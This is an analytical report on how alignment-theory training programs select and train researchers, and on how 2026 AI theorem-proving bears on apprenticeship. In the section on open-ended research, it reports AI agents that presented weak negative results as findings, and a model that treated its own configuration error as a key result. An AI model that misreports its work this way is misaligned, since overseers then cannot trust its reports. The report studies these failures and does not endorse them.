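The nearest thing to a breakdown comes from application data. According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 687 of the 2,203 applicants for summer 2026 chose the theory track and 36 of them received offers, while 1,683 chose the empirical track and 107 received offers. Applicants could choose several tracks, and the program made only 126 offers in all, so at least 17 of the 36 had also chosen the empirical track. Some of those may have ended up running experiments. These figures cover only admissions, and it will be years before anyone knows how many of the 36 stay in theory.

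### Who gets in

Selection can produce a large difference in how many alumni stay in the field, even between programs that teach equally well. Suppose 100 people apply to each of two programs, 20 of them would stay in the field whatever happened, and the training has no effect. A program that fills ten places at random will get two stayers on average. The other program selects from applicants who pass a test, which 80 per cent of the stayers and 20 per cent of the rest can do. Sixteen stayers and sixteen others pass, so a cohort of ten will contain five stayers on average. An outsider who compared the alumni would conclude that the second program was two and a half times as good.

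Kosoy's mathematical problems and Refine's open call could differ in this way. Refine did choose among its applicants, but resourcefulness and unusual ideas are harder to test than the ability to prove a theorem. Kosoy's test probably helps explain why her scholars finish well-defined pieces of work. It less clearly selects people who stay, because strong mathematicians have many other career options.

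MATS itself attributes much of its success to selection. In *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), yams, Jones and colleagues argue that selection matters so much because people need years to learn to contribute and the main research phase lasts ten weeks. They find it more reliable to admit people who are already 90 per cent of the way there than to train even a very fast learner from scratch.

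It is harder to say which tests identify the right people. The unsigned analyses of MATS covered a timed programming test over three cohorts. In a randomly chosen pair of one admitted and one rejected applicant, the admitted applicant had the higher score 70 to 78 per cent of the time. Among those admitted, however, scores had almost no relation to mentors' later ratings. All the information the program had from applications explained between 8 and 34 per cent of the variation in those ratings, depending on the cohort.

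The analyses' recommendation to drop the test or give it less weight may be too hasty. Mentors rated only the people who got in. Most of them had presumably done well on the test, and anyone admitted with a poor score probably had some other strength to make up for it. Under those conditions, even a useful test can look worthless. The same would be true of Kosoy's test, so finding out whether it works would require comparing her scholars with people who failed it.

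Prior commitment could also explain who stays in the field. Some people in Refine and Dovetail had worked on alignment before they arrived, so if they are still in the field three years later, the program may have changed very little. Conversely, a neuroscientist who returns to neuroscience after a PIBBSS fellowship may do so because they already had a career there, rather than because of the training.

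MATS now tries to measure commitment. *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* describes how MATS asked applicants in 2026 to rank the risks from AI and scored their answers out of 100 for how closely they matched a reference ranking. The wider set of analyses describes this as an effective screen that takes little effort to run, and found that a checklist of courses and programs added little. It screens for applicants mentors will want, but nobody has yet shown that it finds those who will last. It could also reject the people Refine was looking for, whose picture of the problem differs from the standard one.

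Comparing applicants who received offers from MATS with those on its waiting list would separate training from selection much better than counting alumni. In 2026, 126 people received offers, and mentors thought well enough of another 63 to put them on the waiting list. If 80 per cent of the first group and 60 per cent of the second were working in AI safety two years later, a comparison of that size would have roughly an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gap. Within the theory track, with 36 offers and 39 people waiting, the gap would have to be above 30 percentage points for the same chance of detection. The comparison would be imperfect because mentors preferred the people they accepted, and some of the others will find places elsewhere. It would also test only MATS against no MATS, not whether method training beats apprenticeship.

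### Who will pay for theory

A trainee who wants to continue needs an income, and employers in AI safety mostly want something other than new theory. In 31 interviews in the winter and spring of 2024, yams and colleagues asked researchers, funders and heads of organisations whom they needed. They sorted researchers into three types:

- Connectors develop original ideas that link theory to experiments. Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger are two of the examples.
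- Iterators run experiments quickly, learn from the results and design the next ones.
- Amplifiers know enough to do research but contribute most as managers and communicators.

The smallest organisations and the safety teams at large AI companies wanted iterators, while organisations with 10 to 30 staff most wanted amplifiers. Connectors were in low demand nearly everywhere, because a small organisation usually forms around one connector's ideas and has no use for a second. Funders of independent researchers had plenty of talented applicants, but wanted more proposals within a few promising directions and fewer speculative new agendas. In a footnote, yams and colleagues add that there were few openings for theoretical research that does not start from current AI methods.

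If the market was similar in late 2022, Refine was training people for a job that hardly existed. A participant with an original but unproven idea needed the kind of grant that funders were reluctant to give. This might explain much of Shimi's count of zero, even if the teaching was not at fault. It also suggests another reason people from these programs start organisations more often than agendas, since running a program is work for an amplifier.

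Kosoy's scholars were only slightly better placed. They had an established agenda, but it was not one of the experimental ones that employers had in mind, and CORAL could not afford to hire many of them. The people who most clearly stayed with an agenda, such as Pathak at CORAL and Harwood and Cross at Dovetail, all had a place in the group that pursued it. That fits the view that money decides who lasts, but groups also keep the people they think are best, so the same cases could also be evidence for selection.

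A reader of the 2024 survey pointed out that asking existing organisations how many connectors they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. The answer measures vacancies, but a field might badly need new agendas that no current employer would pay for. AFFINE's organisers would agree with most of the survey's own recommendation, which was to admit more iterators but give aspiring connectors something closer to a residency, with plenty of discussion and little weight on short-term output.

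MATS repeated the survey with 23 interviews in the last quarter of 2025. Organisations still strongly preferred iterators, but most of the technical organisations expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the daily work of experiments. The description of a connector had also changed, from someone who links theory with experiment to someone who creates entirely new research paradigms, which is much closer to what Refine had wanted. When a reader asked how accurate the earlier survey's predictions had been, MATS had not formally checked them.

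The new interviews also show that, when few senior people have time to supervise, employers rely most on having worked with a candidate themselves or on a recommendation from someone they trust. Some complained that a three-month project is often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who performs well under close supervision. An apprentice therefore leaves with a useful reference but little proof of independence, which a graduate of method training has more chance to show, though they may have nobody well known to vouch for the result.

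Alumni seem to value the reference and the credential nearly as much as the teaching. In the 2025 survey of MATS alumni, 32 people credited the program with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their CV, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a mentor's reference. Grants also matter, because independent research usually depends on grants or savings. MATS reports that within about five months of the program's spring 2024 extension, 61 per cent of its scholars were working full time on AI safety and 33 per cent were doing independent research.

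### Leaving the mentor's topic

*Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields* (Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi, 2020) followed 37,157 mentors and protégés who published in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics or physics between 1960 and 2017. Talented students tend to find distinguished mentors, which makes it hard to tell what the mentor contributed. The study therefore matched mentors who would later win a scientific prize with others whose records looked the same at the time on eleven measures, including citations, number of students and university rank. It then compared the two groups' protégés, counting a future prizewinner's protégés only if they had graduated before the prize.

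The protégés of future prizewinners were 5.2 times as likely to win prizes themselves, and still 2.1 times as likely in a regression with 18,265 observations that adjusted for other differences. More relevant to apprenticeship, the odds of a prize were about 20 per cent higher for each increase of 0.1 on the study's scale of how far a protégé's topics differed from the mentor's. The odds were lower for protégés who wrote a larger share of their papers with the mentor, by 14 per cent for every ten percentage points according to the article's text, or 24 per cent according to its table of results.

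The figure for shared papers may partly reflect how long people stayed in research. Suppose two people each write five papers with an adviser, and one stops at ten papers in total while the other reaches a hundred. The first has shared half of their papers and the second only a twentieth, but the second has had far more time to win a prize. The listed controls include citations and number of co-authors, but not career length.

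Ding, Liu and colleagues, in *Advisor–Advisee Research Overlap and Its Implications for Scientists' Early-Career Performance*, found almost the opposite among 11,289 biomedical scientists who trained under 5,632 advisers in the United States between 1985 and 2009. Those whose research overlapped more with their adviser's won more grants and published more in their first ten years as independent researchers. The study attributes this mainly to the transfer of tacit knowledge, the unstated skill that Polanyi described. The overlap did not make the scientists' early work less disruptive.

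The two findings are compatible if staying close to a mentor helps at first and leaving helps later. The data of Ma and colleagues provide slight support for this. For about ten years after graduation, the protégés of future prizewinners had weaker records than the others, with 28 citations a year against 37, and then moved ahead. Anyone who had judged the two groups after two years, as one has to do with alignment programs, would have picked the group that later fell behind.

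Neither study supports skipping the apprenticeship. The successful protégés who left their mentor's topic had first spent years as that mentor's doctoral students. Their history fits MATS, which plans for apprenticeship first and independence later, better than it fits Refine. But leaving a topic is easier in chemistry than in alignment theory, because a chemist can move to a subject that already has journals, grants and colleagues. Someone who leaves the learning-theoretic agenda may have to build a new agenda.

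These studies also provide little evidence about who stays in research, because prizes go to people who stayed and everyone Ding and colleagues studied had already become a professor. Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues (2018) studied this directly in *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers*, using a sample of 18,856 life scientists, mostly in neuroscience, who had trained under both a graduate and a postdoctoral mentor. They counted people as continuing in research if they later trained at least one person, which 60 per cent never did. They measured how similar two researchers' work was by comparing the vocabulary of their abstracts.

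Trainees were more likely to continue if their two mentors worked on different things and their own papers resembled the work of both, which Liénard and colleagues call synthesis. However, this added fairly little to the model's predictions. When they scored how much each factor improved those predictions, the difference between the mentors scored 0.37, compared with 1.76 for the number of people the postdoctoral mentor had trained, 1.30 for the number the graduate mentor had trained, and 1.82 for the year in which the trainee finished. Trainees who finished later were less likely to continue, because the number of trainees had grown faster than the number of permanent posts.

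A newcomer to alignment theory could try to imitate this by working with Kosoy and then with someone who has a different agenda. But two three-month periods are a poor substitute for a doctorate and a postdoctoral position, and might leave the person with a beginner's grasp of both agendas. The strategy also looks riskier in mathematics and neighbouring fields, which are closer to alignment theory than neuroscience is. *A genealogical approach to academic success* (Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck, 2020) examined more than 95,000 careers and found that having several supervisors helped. Having supervisors with very different expertise made people more likely to train many students later, but also more likely to train none.

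A mentor's attention also seems to matter. *Academic mentees succeed in big groups, but thrive in small groups* (Xing, Fan and colleagues, 2022) used records of 309,654 scientists in chemistry, neuroscience and physics. Among those who graduated in the 1990s, the share who went on to train anyone was 30 to 40 per cent lower for the largest research groups than for the smallest. Those from large groups who did train others had more students and more citations than their counterparts from small groups. If competition for the mentor's time is the cause, Altair had the same problem on a smaller scale, with four fellows.

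The finding that the year of finishing matters probably applies to alignment better than any of the findings about topics, because it depends only on how many people are looking for posts and how many posts there are. Refine's participants looked for work in late 2022, and AFFINE's in the middle of 2026. If AFFINE's participants turn out to last longer, the reason could be changes between those dates in who hires and funds theorists.

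## What AI that proves theorems does to the choice

In 2026, AFFINE's organisers added an argument about AI to their case against settling into a framework early. They argue that AI improves fastest on well-specified problems where a computer can check the answer, such as coding and technical mathematics, because developers can easily reward good performance. They call this "in-frame" research, since somebody has already decided what the problem is. They expect AI's lead in this kind of research to grow, and conclude that people should learn to find the right questions and state them clearly.

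They also think that, by default, people will leave the alignment of superintelligence to weaker AI systems. Even if those systems are trustworthy, the organisers expect people to struggle to evaluate intellectual work they cannot do themselves, and expect the systems to be much better at precisely stated problems than at problems nobody has formulated. Progress would then depend on people who understand the problem well enough to notice when an answer fails to address it. An apprentice who mostly proves what a mentor has already stated would be learning a skill that AI is about to make less valuable.

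### What AI proved and who asked

The premise about mathematics has held up well. OpenAI released 372 mathematical results on 6 October 2026, and *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) picks out about a dozen in theoretical computer science. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP (Aaronson, 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*). This conjecture, from the late 1970s, says that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent of a matrix grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the matrix. The permanent is the determinant without its minus signs (ad + bc instead of ad − bc for a two-by-two matrix).

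People had posed these problems, often decades earlier, which fits AFFINE's argument. But one of the 372 results, the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, rules out a simple version of that argument, in which AI only applies known methods. The conjecture, posed by Subhash Khot, implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating a standard approximation is NP-hard. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, told her husband, Aaronson, that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code".

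A code here is a way of writing an answer as a long table, so that a test can catch most fakes by reading a few entries. If there are ten possible answers, the best-known code, the long code, uses a table with an entry for each of the 1,024 strings of ten bits. If the answer is 3, each entry records the third bit of its string. A noise test picks a random string, flips each bit with, say, 1 per cent probability, and compares the entries for the old and new strings. The two entries differ 1 per cent of the time in a genuine table, but about 6 per cent of the time in a table that records each string's majority bit, if the strings are long. Moshkovitz reported that the AI's proof uses some "crazy recursive construction" instead of the long code or its more compact relative, the short code.

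AI can therefore invent a concept that specialists had not thought of. However, Khot's conjecture specified what the new code had to achieve, and a computer could check that it did. Alignment theorists might get equally inventive definitions from AI wherever they can say precisely what a definition must do, but they mostly cannot do this yet for words like "agent" or "value".

### How AI does on open-ended research

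The evidence on less well-defined work comes mostly from machine learning. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and further credit for experiments, and had to write a paper good enough for a top conference. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers and gave one 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

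The agents did all the engineering without help. They proposed directions very close to those the authors had taken, so they did not fail for lack of ideas. But they tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, they added caveats instead of redesigning the research. They left more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

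These failures only partly match AFFINE's diagnosis. People had supplied the questions, but the agents lacked the judgement to tell when an answer was inadequate or when to start again. Someone who can find good questions but cannot recognise bad answers would be in a similar position. Wentworth's exercises in finding flaws address this skill, and so does a mentor who tells an apprentice to abandon a proof.

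Epoch AI, a research group, found a similar pattern when it tried models on its own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that AI could generate promising research directions but struggled to turn them into usable experiments. In one pilot, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on the length of answers that 22 per cent of runs returned nothing, then treated this as a key finding about the models it was testing. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) found that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts. The two reports are compatible, since a research direction can be promising without being new.

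*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes another test, in which models had to discover a training technique as good as a recently published one. The best attempt achieved 15 per cent of the published method's gains, after an adjustment for slower training, and seemed to copy earlier methods. Newer models that had probably seen the published paper during training also fell short of its results, so carrying out an idea was difficult too, even in a field where AI writes code very well.

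Unlike these tests, *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) let the AI choose the question, and produced five papers without research input from people. AI reviewers rated the papers good enough or borderline for a workshop but below main-conference standard, and rated their novelty and generality low. Changing the one or two sentences that set the research area changed the kind of research the AI produced. These results are the most direct support for AFFINE's view, although nobody had checked how the AI reviewers' ratings compare with human ones. A survey, *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), cites a finding that research agents explored a narrower range of questions than people do, but the models in that test dated from 2024 and 2025.

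*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. Part of its evidence is the two rejected papers, which come from a study Kapoor co-led, so the essay adds little independent support. The rejections show that a gap existed in the summer of 2026, but a single test cannot show that it is growing. The agents that wrote the papers ran on Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic has since surpassed. In November, METR, which evaluates AI models, reported that capabilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). A newcomer who spends three years learning to find good questions is betting that AI will still be bad at it in 2029.

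### The reply from depth

A supporter of apprenticeship can accept most of this evidence and still draw the opposite conclusion. If AI can quickly prove an agenda's open lemmas (the smaller statements its theory needs), researchers are left to decide whether the definitions capture the problem, and that takes deep knowledge of the agenda.

For example, a computer could check the proof that Matolcsi's absurd policy has low regret, but somebody had to know what the low-regret standard was for and see that it was too weak.

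Faster proofs make such judgements a larger part of the job. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, with four spent on choosing and revising definitions and six on proofs. If AI makes the proofs twenty times faster, they take 0.3 weeks and the whole project takes 4.3, a little less than half the original time. Definitions then account for 93 per cent of the work time, up from 40, so a trainee who is bad at them has almost nothing left to contribute.

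Some of the questions that AI answered in 2026 also came from people with deep expertise. *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (Aaronson, 2026) describes one that Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed in 2009 about polynomials whose inputs are bits and whose values lie between 0 and 1. Under the conjecture, if such a polynomial has a low degree and its value varies enough, at least one of its inputs has a substantial influence. Aaronson and Ambainis had already proved that the conjecture would rule out a large class of quantum speedups, so they knew what followed as soon as AI proved it. They found their question by specialising, whereas AFFINE teaches people to search for questions before they specialise.

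The comparison has limits, because researchers in quantum computing agree on what a speedup is. Someone deep in a mistaken alignment agenda could pose equally precise questions whose answers have no bearing on real AI. AI might make this worse, since a steady supply of new theorems can make an agenda look successful. But AI could also expose a bad agenda sooner by refuting its conjectures. According to Aaronson, one of OpenAI's October results settled a problem about quantum circuits the opposite way from what most specialists had expected.

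In *Claude-shaped science*, the physicist Matthew Schwartz (2026) describes building a toolkit for exact calculations with Claude, which then found connections to ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields. Many of these connections were technically correct but of little scientific interest until specialists steered the work towards questions that mattered in their fields. A generalist mentor who relies on AI to judge trainees' ideas might likewise approve ideas that are correct but of little interest.

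AFFINE's own argument gives one reason to favour depth. If people struggle to evaluate work they cannot do, those who supervise AI on alignment theory need to be able to do much of that theory themselves. Automatic proof checkers reduce this burden, but they confirm only that a conclusion follows from the definitions.

### Who would still take an apprentice

Deep knowledge of one agenda may stay valuable while apprenticeships become harder to get. Mentors have taken on newcomers partly in return for research help, but the modest projects on Kosoy's 2025 list are close to what AI now does well, so a busy mentor may prefer to give those projects to a model. Newcomers would still learn something from them, as the physics students Kuhn described learned from problems that others had already solved, but the mentor would get little in return.

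Apprentices also risk losing their project halfway through. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) describes three computer scientists who rushed to publish their own milestone because of rumours of a coming AI proof. AI companies are less likely to take an interest in an obscure lemma in infra-Bayesianism, but its author or anyone else with access to a strong model could attempt it in an afternoon.

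AI could remove a serious handicap for people trained in the style of Refine, whose participants had to wait until the end of the program for technical criticism from specialists. A participant today could ask a model to formalise an idea and look for a counterexample on the day they had the idea. Moshkovitz imagined a future for mathematics that would be "heavenly if you have vision/creative ideas that AI could help check and implement". Such help also weakens the case for admitting only people who can already prove original theorems.

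Researchers still need to understand the mathematics when AI can prove theorems. Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper impossible to read without AI, so she asked GPT-6 Astra what one component was supposed to guarantee. It produced an answer by combining statements from throughout the paper. She knew which component to ask about and what a reasonable guarantee would look like, but a newcomer with a promising idea usually would not.

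### Asking authors to explain their proofs

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has changed its rules because of this problem. According to its *Explaining the New Policies*, AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem, the area or why anyone studies it. The organisers worry about talks by authors who cannot answer basic questions or say what to work on next.

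STOC 2027 therefore requires every submission to include a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author explains the main ideas and difficulties. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow authors to use AI for slides and editing, but an author has to give the talk and appear on screen. Reviewers may reject even a technically strong paper for a poor talk.

Theorists who have to choose among many correct proofs evidently treat understanding as scarce. But the rules also respond to the number of submissions. STOC's public list shows 1,665, up from about 800 in each of the two previous years, despite a new limit of five per author. The video is partly meant to discourage people from submitting whatever a model produces.

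Alignment programs could borrow the idea with little effort. A ten-week project that ends in a theorem used to be reasonable evidence that a trainee had learned the agenda, and now it may not be. AFFINE's peer teaching and the explanations that Dovetail's first fellows wrote both test whether a trainee understands the work, which a finished proof no longer does, though neither practice began as a response to AI. They don't show that the trainee can tell a good definition from a bad one, since a person can explain a flawed framework clearly.

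### How researchers and programs are adapting

Reports from agent foundations researchers about working with AI are still brief. Abram Demski, who gave a talk at AFFINE, found that Claude Opus 4.8 had passed a tipping point, after which he felt he could "just keep going and keep making progress". AFFINE's organisers found its successor, Fable, much better still at technical mathematical research. Both comments suggest that AI already speeds up theoretical work for people who know what they want to prove, but they don't show whether it has helped anyone find a better formulation of the alignment problem.

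There is less evidence that teaching has changed. AFFINE plans to add workshops on proposing and breaking ideas to its next seminar, but its organisers attribute their changes mainly to lessons from the first one. AFFINE also hopes to eventually build a hub that supports several research organisations. In 2026, Kosoy still required her PIBBSS fellows to choose from her list of projects.

One theory stream at MATS comes close to combining the two approaches. Its fellows either study heuristic arguments, which explain why a mathematical statement is probably true without proving it, or look for ways to estimate quantities by using a system's structure instead of random sampling. Each fellow discusses a few projects with the mentor, tries them out, and is expected to focus almost entirely on one by the third week. Applicants need a strong background in mathematics, physics or computer science.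 The mentor prefers those who can already do productive research "in the absence of formal problem statements", which is the skill AFFINE wants to teach.
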